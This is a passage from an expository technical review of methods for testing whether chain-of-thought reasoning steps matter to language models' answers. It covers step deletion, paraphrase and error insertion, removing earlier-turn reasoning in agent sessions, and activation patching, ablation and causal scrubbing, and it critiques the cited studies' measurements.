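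Some traces are as repetitive as the score suggests. In an 86-step trace about the domain of log x², the first step was enough to reach the answer, and the model spent the other 85 deriving the result again or questioning what "log" meant. But in a 45-step trace converting between number bases, no opening shorter than the full trace was enough.

When GPT-4o-mini answered from the openings, the removable share fell by 57 to 60 points for those written by Qwen3-30B-Thinking and by 11 to 20 points for those written by DeepSeek-R1. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from its own style of reasoning. Qwen3 may also just be better than GPT-4o-mini at solving the problems.

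### Searching for a sufficient subset

Deleting many steps together is a way around redundancy, because the search can remove the copies of a result as well as the original. Nikankin and colleagues did this with five open models and two sets of mathematics problems, using only questions that the models usually failed without reasoning. Their procedure had four stages:

1. Remove every step that states the answer or is enough to produce it alone. Discard the trace if the remaining steps no longer lead to the right answer.
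2. Cut what is left to the shortest opening that still leads to the right answer.
3. Estimate how strongly each step influences each later one, using gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in one step's input would alter the probabilities of a later step's tokens. Working back from the last step, keep the steps with the most direct or indirect influence.
4. Try deleting the remaining steps one at a time, least influential first. Make a deletion permanent only if at least four of five forced answers are still right and the text is still probable enough.

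They call the last condition attainability:

Attainability = 1 − (PPL(subset) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace))

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A subset scores 1 if it is as probable as the full trace, and 0 if it is as improbable as the right answer straight after the question. Subsets had to score at least 0.8, which is a fairly loose limit. For example, if the perplexity is 1.5 for the full trace and 11.5 for the bare answer, a subset with a perplexity of 3.5 would still pass, although its average surprisal is 1.25 per token, compared with 0.41 for the full trace.

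The subsets stayed about the same size at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 but grew at 0.99. The researchers think the extra steps only keep the text close to what the model would write. The number of steps that count as necessary therefore depends partly on how natural the remaining text has to be.

The gradient method left 18 to 31 percent, as noted earlier. Deleting steps in random order left 22 to 33 percent, and did slightly better than gradients for OLMo-3 on one set of problems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose and ranked the steps by reading them, 31 to 43 percent remained. Since random order did nearly as well as the best method, repeated trial deletion probably explains most of the reduction.

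On the larger problem set, 2,808 correct traces from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached this stage, but only 938 still led to the right answer after the answer-stating steps were removed. For GPT-OSS-20B, 2,430 of 3,578 did. In the discarded traces, the forced answer may have depended on a restated result, or the gaps themselves may have caused the model to answer incorrectly. The final percentages describe only the traces that still led to the right answer.

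Nikankin and colleagues also edited one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or replacing its activations with averages from other contexts. They report that in the vast majority of cases, the edit made no meaningful difference to how often the forced answer was right. They attribute this to redundancy, which fits what Zhai and colleagues found about the endings of traces. However, deletion and filler generally changed the activations of later steps more than the other two edits, so the edits altered the model's computation even when the answer stayed the same. Sampling five answers per trace would also miss small effects.

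The study's main claim is that a step's importance is visible in a model's activations. Small classifiers could tell removable steps from important ones with roughly 80 percent accuracy or better, using activations from before the model generated any later steps. Gemini reached at most about 60 percent from the text. Classifiers trained on the results of the random-order search did about as well, so the gradient ranking did not create the pattern. This is good evidence that the labels reflect something real in the models, but weaker evidence that the models used the "important" steps in their original runs, because the labels come from what happens after deletion.

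### Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns

In an agent session, a model repeatedly reasons, calls software tools and reads the results. Deletion is also routine in these sessions, because some services don't pass old reasoning back to the model. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's servers strip reasoning from old turns and DeepSeek advises discarding it, while OpenAI recommends carrying it forward. A gap that would be odd in the middle of a mathematics trace may therefore be normal in an agent session.

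Li and colleagues ran eight open models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. They compared keeping all the reasoning, deleting it from every earlier turn, and deleting it from only the first 40 percent of turns. They always kept the tool calls, their results and the current turn's reasoning. They ran each model three times per condition with different random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

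| Model | Size (billions) | All reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted | First 40% of turns deleted | Loss from full deletion, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 32 | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | +51.3 (47.2 to 55.3) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 9 | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | +16.5 (13.1 to 20.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 32 | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | +1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 16.8 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.1) |
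| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | −0.5 (−3.2 to 2.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 14 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) |

The effects ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 51.3. Model size did not explain the differences, since the three 32-billion-parameter models alone covered almost the whole range.

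Models sometimes made many more tool calls without their earlier reasoning, even when the success rate didn't change. In one task, Qwen3-8B made 6 tool calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, and finished both times. R1-Distill-14B issued the same directory-listing command 418 times in one session after losing the reasoning from its early turns. Baichuan-M2 tended to stop early, in one session after a single call.

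Partial deletion sometimes did more harm than full deletion. Deleting the reasoning from only the early turns lowered GLM-Z1-32B's score by 5.3 points, while deleting it from every previous turn lowered the score by 1.3. The difference is about three standard errors by the study's formula. Lost information can't easily explain it, because full deletion removes more. Having reasoning in only some turns may itself hurt the model's performance.

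The study includes three validity checks. The local scoring program agreed with the deployed version on all nine Qwen3-8B cells. The large losses appeared with every seed, ranging from 47.2 to 53.8 points for Baichuan-M2. A 10-point loss for GLM-Z1-32B in an earlier 40-task trial shrank to 1.3 points at full scale, which shows that small samples can mislead.

These checks make it unlikely that the largest effects are noise or scoring errors, but they don't show whether the effects came from losing the deleted content or from the gap it left. They also don't confirm that the kept reasoning reached every model. The experiment passed each request through the model's official chat template, which formats a conversation as text. If a template automatically drops old reasoning, the conditions would be identical and the measured effect would be zero.

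The models also did not all run on the same tasks. Both models with large losses ran on a pool of 200, while five of the others ran on 794. This probably doesn't explain the spread, since Ling-mini-2.0 lost nothing on 200 tasks. Qwen3-32B also stayed between 53.0 and 56.5 percent on a 200-task subset, whether the researchers deleted none, some or all of its earlier reasoning. They tried these graded deletions only on this model, which is insensitive to deletion, so the result is weak evidence about Baichuan-M2. R1-Distill-14B's gain is also hard to interpret, because the model almost always failed and about a fifth of its sessions were invalid.

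Li and colleagues define sensitivity as a property of a model version under a fixed set of tasks and a fixed protocol. The protocol can change the results considerably. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's multi-turn BFCL results by about 3 to 5 percent, whereas Li and colleagues found no benefit. Liu, Qian and colleagues also found that changing only the format of the conversation history shifted results by 6 to 8 percent.

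The effect of deleting reasoning also depends on the task. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted all of an agent's earlier reasoning on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. Its average score rose from 0.627 to 0.718, with most of the gain coming from the security tasks. In more controlled tests, the same kind of deletion lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to a file, clearing its reasoning made no difference. Reasoning seems to matter most when it contains a plan or result that isn't recorded anywhere else.

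The Qwen3 models probably did so well without their old reasoning because they could work out again what they had lost. Li and colleagues always kept the current turn's reasoning, and Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found that earlier reasoning added little in their file-moving tasks if Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B also reasoned afresh before each action. Earlier reasoning did help in longer sessions and when the agent did no new reasoning.

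How text is deleted can matter as much as how much is deleted. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found that software agents coped much better with losing reasoning than with losing tool output. When the researchers deleted half of the tool output as scattered tokens, 67 of one agent's runs got stuck in loops, compared with 8 when they deleted whole turns. The two methods remove different information, but the contrast suggests that leaving text in fragments does harm beyond the loss of information.

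### Could training explain the spread?

If a model always had its earlier reasoning available in training, it might do badly when that reasoning is removed because the stripped history is unlike its training data. This should not be a problem for a model trained on histories with the earlier reasoning already removed.

Models probably differ in how much reasoning from earlier turns they have seen in training, though the evidence is indirect. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model designed to carry its full reasoning from turn to turn, which did better on agent benchmarks with this reasoning than without it. Liu and colleagues note that many multi-turn datasets leave the reasoning out.

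Li and colleagues do not test this explanation. They suggest looking at training lineage, but they don't report what histories the eight models were trained on or compare versions of one model trained with and without old reasoning. Baichuan-M2 may have failed because stripped histories were unlike its training data, or because the deleted reasoning contained plans it couldn't reconstruct. In the first case, the 51-point loss greatly overstates the importance of that reasoning, and in the second it may be about right. Retraining the model on stripped histories and repeating the measurement would help distinguish these explanations.

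### The direction of the error

The table compares each score with the total effect of losing the step naturally, except where it states otherwise.

| Edit | What is unusual | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one step, then force an answer | The join inside the trace | Too low, because later steps still contain the result; too high if the gap creates a contradiction |
| Delete one step, then let the model continue | The join inside the trace | Usually too low, because the model can also redo the work |
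| Keep only a sufficient subset | Many joins | Too many steps look necessary, because some only keep the text coherent |
| Truncate, then force an answer | The early ending | Too high for the step at the cut, because the later steps are gone too |
| Truncate, then let the model continue | Nothing | Too low as a measure of what the step contributed in the original run, because the model can write it again |
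| Replace the whole trace with filler | The entire trace | Too high as a measure of reliance on the reasoning |
| Delete earlier turns' reasoning | Depends on the model's training | Too high if the gap confuses the model; too low if it can redo the work |

Comparing the answers a model is forced to give just before and just after a step removes most of the error from truncation. Both traces still end unnaturally early, and the effects of this cancel only if forcing an answer disturbs the model equally at both points. Equal disturbance is least likely when the step completes a calculation, because answering is much more natural after the result than before it.

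## Paraphrasing steps, inserting errors and borrowing text from other models

Deleting a step joins two steps that weren't adjacent in the original reasoning. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the step with a paraphrase, a false version of it, or a sentence from another model. Each replacement is meant to change only one thing, but it usually changes something else too.

The correction in the pencil trace read "Hmm, wait, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so it's 408." A paraphrase might read "Splitting 24 into 20 and 4 gives 340 + 68 = 408." The paraphrase keeps the arithmetic but drops the hesitation, which hinted that line 1 was wrong.

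| Edit | Intended change | Should stay the same | Often changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Wording | Meaning, order of steps | Hedging, tone, length, author |
| Inserted error | One claim | Style, grammar, length | Plausibility |
| Small change to a number | One value | Wording, grammar, length | Agreement with other lines |
| Another model's text | Author | Topic, correctness | Style, and how much the text gives away |

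Paraphrasing a step can serve as a control. If only the step's meaning matters, rewording it should not change the answers, and any drop in accuracy is bias in the sense defined earlier. An inserted error, by contrast, should lead a model that relies on the step to a wrong answer.

### Seven edits to nine models' traces

The two kinds of edit gave nearly the opposite results in a large experiment by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and kept only problems that every model had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's own correct trace at the step nearest to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, made one of seven edits there, and had the same model write the rest eight times. This produced about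 2.9 million continuations. The edits were:

- adding a correct next step written by Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model
- having that model paraphrase everything before the cut
- inserting random characters into the last step until they made up a third of it
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical fact
- replacing the last step with the start of some reasoning about an unrelated topic

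They count a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer, and conclude that reasoning models are mostly robust. Edits early in the trace generally did the most harm. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics after an edit 10 percent of the way through the trace.

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | False fact | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Unrelated opening | Paraphrase |
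|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85% | 82% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 83% | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97% | 97% | 98% | 89% | 93% | 95% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 78% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 97% | 84% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 81% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 92% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
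| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 83% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99% | 99% | 99.6% | 93% | 49% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99% | 99% | 99.6% | 99% | 85% | 97% | 99% |

Inserting a wrong step never lowered accuracy by more than 4 points compared with inserting a correct one. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B was still right 99 percent of the time after five wrong steps with a paragraph of its own reasoning between them, although the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63 percent after one wrong step to 46 percent after five. The models were generally robust, but EXAONE-Deep-32B lost half its correct answers after an unrelated opening, and QwQ-32B was right less often when Wikipedia text was inserted late in the trace (77 percent) than when it was inserted early.

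These rates are hard to interpret, partly because some of the "wrong" steps may have been right. In the paper's example, the problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the number equal to 12 less than nine times the number, which is correct. Recovering from a true statement is easy, though one example can't show how common such steps were.

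The rates also include mistakes that a model would have made without any edit, because solving a problem once doesn't guarantee solving it again. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus did slightly better after a wrong step than after a correct one, so the errors probably didn't cause most of its shortfall. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) handles this better by expressing each model's success after an edit as a percentage of its success without one.

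### Doubt as a way of recovering

Models often recovered by openly questioning the edited text. After the Wikipedia paragraph, one wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and went back to the problem. The same model also wrote "Wait" after the correct step written by Qwen-2.5, before deciding the step was right.

Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit doubted the earlier reasoning. In unedited traces, it labelled 15.3 percent of sentences as doubting. This share jumped immediately after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least after a correct step and most after irrelevant or false text. The labelling model wrongly flagged 12 percent of the non-doubting sentences in a validation set, so much of the 15.3 percent may be false alarms, and the jumps are better evidence than the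 absolute level.

Traces that ended in the right answer contained slightly more doubt, but this correlation doesn't show that doubt helped. Adding the word "Wait" after the edit was a better test. On the logic problems, with the edit at the 10 percent mark, adding it raised the share of problems with a majority of right answers by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step. Doubt seems to matter most when a model would otherwise continue with the wrong subject. After a wrong step, most models recovered anyway, so they had little to gain.

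Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced doubt. Doubting sentences made up 6.8 percent of the sentences in the paraphrased openings and 7.6 percent of those the models wrote next, both about half the normal level, as the models continued in the more assertive style. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. At the 10 percent mark in mathematics, accuracy for six of the nine models was 6 to 19 percentage points lower after a paraphrase than after an added correct step.

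Changes of meaning can explain only a little of the lower accuracy after paraphrasing. GPT-5.1 judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original in 93 percent of sampled mathematics traces and 98 percent of sampled science traces. Yet in science, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was right 91 percent of the time after an added correct step and 70 percent after a paraphrase. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the figures were 80 and 56 percent.

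Von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss to suppressed doubt. The paraphrase may also have changed the style of text the model was continuing. Qwen-2.5's prose resembles an ordinary worked solution, which is usually short and contains few checks, and a model that continues in that style will check less. Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase recovered only 3 points on the logic problems, which suggests that missing doubt is not the whole cause, although one word is a weak remedy. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could tell paraphrased text from original text with up to 99.6 percent accuracy, so the two clearly differed in the models' internal representations. The classifier was less accurate for most of the other edits.

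### The outliers in trace length

Recovery also costs text. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each trace after an edit with the original, leaving out the inserted part. These are five of the nine models:

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Wikipedia text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% | −44% |
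| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% | −37% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +18% | +158% | +238% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +390% | +625% | +331% |

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much as before even after a harmless edit. Its traces grew slightly more after a correct step than after a wrong one, so the growth can't be mainly a reaction to errors. A likelier cause is the way the experiment restarted the model, because the original traces used each model's recommended sampling settings, whereas the continuations used one set of settings for all models. A few extremely long traces could also have raised the average, since a single trace that grows by 4,000 percent adds 400 percentage points to the average growth of ten traces. Continuing some traces from the same points without an edit would show how much of the growth comes from the restart.

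These outliers distort the averages. Adding a correct step lengthened traces by an average of 50 percent across all nine models, but by 6 percent without Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Paraphrasing appears to lengthen traces by 28 percent on average, although seven of the nine models wrote less. Without Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Llama-Nemotron-8B, paraphrasing shortened them by 46 percent on average.

The paper's figure of about 60 percent shortening after paraphrasing fits three models in the full results, and four of five when only the first tenth of the trace was paraphrased. In those early cases, leaving the paraphrased part out of the count could explain a drop of at most about a tenth of the length, so most of the shortening is real. The shortening didn't always do harm, since QwQ-32B's traces shrank by 44 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

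### How recovery hides a step's importance

Recovery from an inserted error can hide a step's importance, as it can after a deletion. If the model catches the error in 95 percent of continuations, the answer rate barely changes, even though the model had to redo the work each time. A paraphrase can instead make a step's content seem more important than it is. If the paraphrase keeps the step's meaning but makes the model less careful, a researcher could mistake the effect of style for the effect of content.

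Examining how the model recovers from an altered step removes some of the ambiguity. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) alters one step, cuts the trace after it and has the model continue. It then distinguishes whether the model bypasses the error, corrects it, or carries it through to a wrong answer. The paper avoids the simpler method of showing the model the whole altered trace and asking for an answer in a new turn, because the model could then solve the question again from scratch.

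*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* treats any recovery as evidence that the written reasoning did not determine the answer. That seems too strong when the model corrects the error. A model that writes "wait, no" and fixes a number has used the altered step, since the step changed what it wrote next. Bypassing the step without correcting it is better evidence that the model didn't need it.

Checking the reasoning and the answer separately can reveal cases where the answer is right even though the written reasoning still contains an inserted error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning, then compares both the continued trace and the final answer with the correct solution.

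The effect of an inserted error also depends on whether it appears in the model's own thinking or in the user's message. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step in the model's thinking typically lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percent compared with giving the question alone, though Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected. The interfaces to closed models generally don't let users insert text into the thinking, so the researchers put the step in the user's message, and the results no longer followed the same pattern. A model may well treat a mistake differently when it appears to be someone else's.

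### Text from other models

Replacing a step with another model's writing changes the author as well as the content. When von Recum and colleagues edited one model's trace at the 30 percent mark and had a different model finish it, the change of author made little difference, and accuracy depended far more on the ability of the model that finished the trace. QwQ-32B was right on 97 to 98 percent of problems when it continued the traces of two weaker models, compared with 99 percent on its own. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on about 67 percent with stronger models' traces and 65 percent with its own.

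This doesn't hold for every model or every kind of borrowed text. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether 15 open models could recover when distracting text from other reasoners interrupted their reasoning. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores but recovered only 33.4 percent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 percent of the time. Size and benchmark scores therefore don't reliably predict how a model will react, so researchers need to measure recovery in the model they are studying.

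A step borrowed from another model can also contain a result that the original step lacked. The answer rate can then rise, which makes the original step seem harmful. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave models progressively longer openings of another model's trace. When the receiving models had to answer competition problems immediately, they mostly extracted an answer that the trace already contained. When they could keep reasoning, they also benefited from parts written before the answer appeared.

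### Mistakes and paraphrases in 2023

Both kinds of edit are older than reasoning models. Lanham and colleagues truncated the reasoning of their 175-billion-parameter assistant. They also had a second model write a mistaken version of one sentence, discarded everything after it, and let the assistant continue to an answer. In one problem, 30 percent of a population owns a television and 24 percent of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is that 7.2 percent of the population owns at least four. The edit changed 24 to 20 percent. The assistant then calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

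The area over the curve, again roughly the share of answers that changed, ranged from 0.07 on the easier science questions to 0.52 on algebra. It was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than for early answering on all eight sets of questions. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because the assistant wrote new reasoning after each mistake, and two samples could reach different answers even without an edit. However, up to a fifth of the edits may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would make the gap smaller.

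Lanham and colleagues used the paraphrase test to check whether useful information was hidden in the assistant's choice of words. A model that was not given the question reworded the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and each time the assistant wrote the rest. They never paraphrased the whole text, because its last sentences nearly always state the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, so they concluded that the benefit of the reasoning was unlikely to come from its wording.

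That conclusion is consistent with the losses that von Recum and colleagues found. The 2023 samples were short, direct explanations, so a paraphrase had little backtracking or hesitation to remove. Modern traces depend much more on both. Paraphrasing may therefore be a poor control for a reasoning model, even though it was a fair one for the 2023 assistant.

### Changing only the numbers

In the smallest rewrite, Zhao and colleagues change only the numbers, adding a random nonzero offset between −3 and 3 to each before forcing an answer. Their "true-thinking score" is the average size of the necessity and sufficiency measures defined earlier.

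The score uses the probability of the answer the model gave after its full trace, whether that answer was right or wrong. Suppose altering line 2 of the arithmetic example lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.15 when line 1 is intact, and from 0.30 to 0.05 when line 1 is altered too. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ · (0.80 + 0.25) = 0.525.

Few steps score that high. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's steps averaged about 0.03 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with only 6.4 percent scoring above 0.3 and 2.3 percent above 0.7. Across the larger models, most steps with scores near zero were calculations. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training a smaller Nemotron model on traces pruned this way cut its reasoning on one benchmark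 from 732 to 488 tokens with no loss of accuracy. This is a reduction of a third, but the paper reports it as 66 percent, which is the share that remained.

Changing a number slightly avoids some of the problems with other rewrites because it keeps the hedging, the length and the author's voice. Forcing an immediate answer also prevents the model from writing "wait" and starting again. But the altered number can still be very improbable. A model that can multiply would almost never write 17 × 24 = 410, however natural the sentence looks, and it may ignore the number or recompute the product internally.

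In one of the paper's examples, a step checks a trigonometric simplification, and the offsets turn a 1 into a 4 and change several exponents, which makes the algebra nonsense. The probability of the model's answer changes by less than one part in a hundred billion. The model clearly didn't follow the altered check, but it might have followed a plausible mistake.

Other features of the test also affect the score. Altering every earlier number separately makes the earlier text contradict itself. The original answer may then be so unlikely that no single step can restore it, which pushes the sufficiency measure towards zero. The researchers delete steps that contain no numbers, so many planning steps get a deletion score instead. Altering a number in a line that states the final answer can produce a high score because the model copies the altered number. This may be one reason later steps scored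 higher on average.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their score with one based on deletion. For each score, they calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added that difference to the activations of altered steps that a model had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this made the Qwen model follow the error in 55 percent of cases with their score and 1.5 percent with the deletion score. But most of the advantage may come from the sufficiency measure. In a separate test, the rate fell from 38 to 10 percent when they used only the necessity measure, which still relied on altered numbers. The 55 percent result also suggests that the model had access to information from the ignored steps but gave it little weight. It could have done so because the original step was decorative or because the altered one was obviously wrong, and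 the score is low in both cases.

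## Zeroing, averaging or swapping a step's internal activations

Researchers who can run a model on their own machines can leave the text of a trace unchanged and alter the activations that the model computes from one step. This avoids the awkward joins and borrowed prose that come from editing the text, but it creates a similar problem inside the network. During training, the later layers only received activations that the earlier layers produced, and an altered activation may be unlike any of them.

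Most of the evidence comes from interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally, and concerns small models predicting one word after a short prompt. It applies to reasoning traces mainly by analogy, because a trace takes thousands of successive predictions, and each can depend on both the altered activations and the text the model has written since.

### Activations, attention and patching

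A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers (48 in the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied). Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total at a token's position the residual stream. Any number the model computes along the way is an activation.

In each layer, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately, while attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. For each token, a head gives that token and the tokens before it weights that sum to one, then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. In the pencil trace, a head processing the 408 in line 3 might put most of its weight on the 408 in line 2. If the text stays fixed, a step can affect how the model processes later tokens only through attention.

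Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The model predicts "Rome".
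3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark. Researchers often measure this using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then:

Share restored = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

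With invented values of 4 for the clean run, −4 for the corrupted run and 2 for the patched run, the share is 6/8, or 0.75.

Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting from a normal run and overwriting a component's activation with a value that contains no information about the input. They call this ablation.

### Removing a step inside the model

The simplest way to remove a step internally is to block attention to it by zeroing the attention weights from later tokens to the step's tokens. The remaining weights usually grow so that they still sum to one. If researchers block attention in every layer and head, later tokens receive nothing from the step. The calculation is then the same as if they had deleted the step's text, except that later tokens keep their old position numbers. Blocking attention therefore has the same main weakness as deletion, which is that the model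 can still copy 408 if line 3 still contains it.

The alternative is to overwrite the activations at the step's tokens. Let h(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let x′ be another input drawn at random from the same data. The three standard replacements are:

Zero ablation: h(x) → 0

Mean ablation: h(x) → the average of h over the data

Resample ablation: h(x) → h(x′)

The component's importance is the resulting change in the model's output or in its loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are.

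An invented example shows how these can disagree. Suppose a component produces two numbers, a and b, and that on four equally common inputs they are (4, 1), (5, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 5). Their mean is (3, 3). All four points lie on a circle around the mean, 2.24 units away, so none is close to it. The point (0, 0) is 4.12 units from the nearest of them.

Suppose also that the next layer uses only the gap between the two numbers, |a − b|, which is 3 on every input. The component then gives the next layer no information about which input the model received. If the original activation is (4, 1), the replacements have these effects:

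| Replacement | New activation | Gap | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| Mean | (3, 3) | 0 | −3 |
| Resample | Any of the four | 3 | 0 |

The component's output never helps the next layer distinguish one input from another. Zero and mean ablation still make the component look important because they produce a gap of 0, which never occurs naturally.

Each internal change resembles an edit to the text:

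| Change inside the model | Closest edit to the text |
|---|---|
| Block all attention to the step | Deletion |
| Zero ablation | A blank where the model expects words |
| Mean ablation | The same filler in every trace |
| Resample ablation | A step pasted in from an unrelated trace |
| Swap from a closely matched run | A change to one number or claim |

Apart from blocked attention, these are loose comparisons, because an overwritten activation doesn't have to correspond to any possible text.

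Researchers who overwrite activations also have to choose a layer, and a late one may miss the step's influence. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted parts of short inputs, then patched in clean activations at different positions. In the first layer of a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching corrupted positions had almost no effect, and most of the effect came from patching uncorrupted ones. They found the same general pattern in pretrained language models, on prompts of at most 250 tokens. If reasoning steps behave similarly, then overwriting a step in a late layer does little because its information has already reached later tokens.

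### Causal scrubbing and the argument for resampling

The best-known argument for resample ablation comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues. Causal scrubbing tests explanations of how a network produces some behaviour. The researcher draws a diagram of the supposed calculation and matches each box to a part of the network.

In one of Redwood's examples, the input contains three numbers. Part A supposedly checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the results by checking whether either is true. The third number and part C supposedly don't matter. If this explanation is right, swapping A's activation on (5, 6, 7) for its activation on (8, 0, 4) should be harmless, because both inputs start with a number above 3. C's activation can come from any input.

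The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a random reference input and start from the network's output.
2. For each relevant part that feeds into the current one, pick a random input that gives the same value in the diagram. Repeat the procedure on that part, using the new input as the reference.
3. For the irrelevant parts that feed into the current one, use their activations on a single random input.
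4. Compute the output from these replacements, and average the loss over many repetitions.

If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay the same. Redwood reports the result as a percentage, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random.

Redwood prefers resampling because it directly tests whether a part contains information relevant to the task. Researchers who say a part doesn't matter usually mean that it contains no such information. They rarely mean that the network would work with any activations there, since extremely large ones would break almost any network. Resampling keeps the normal range of activations and removes only their connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the normal variation, which the network may depend on, as it does in the ring example.

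Redwood tested the method on a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. An explanation based on the three most important attention heads recovered 88 percent of the performance, and a more detailed one recovered 72 percent. In a two-layer language model, Redwood tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. In its simple form, this account recovered only 35 percent, while a revised version recovered 86 percent.

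These numbers are hard to interpret. One author later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and said that an explanation scoring 20 or 50 percent could be nearly good enough or almost useless. In the same discussion, an author described how the results contributed to Redwood's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later. The method also becomes slow in densely connected networks, since it may have to follow every path from the output back to the input.

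False explanations can also pass the test. Causal scrubbing can't tell two features apart if they always occur together in the data, and it can miss errors that cancel out. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example in which the model receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model actually just copies the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false explanation is that it copies the second bit. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the first bit at random, with these results:

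| Input | Correct output | Model's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

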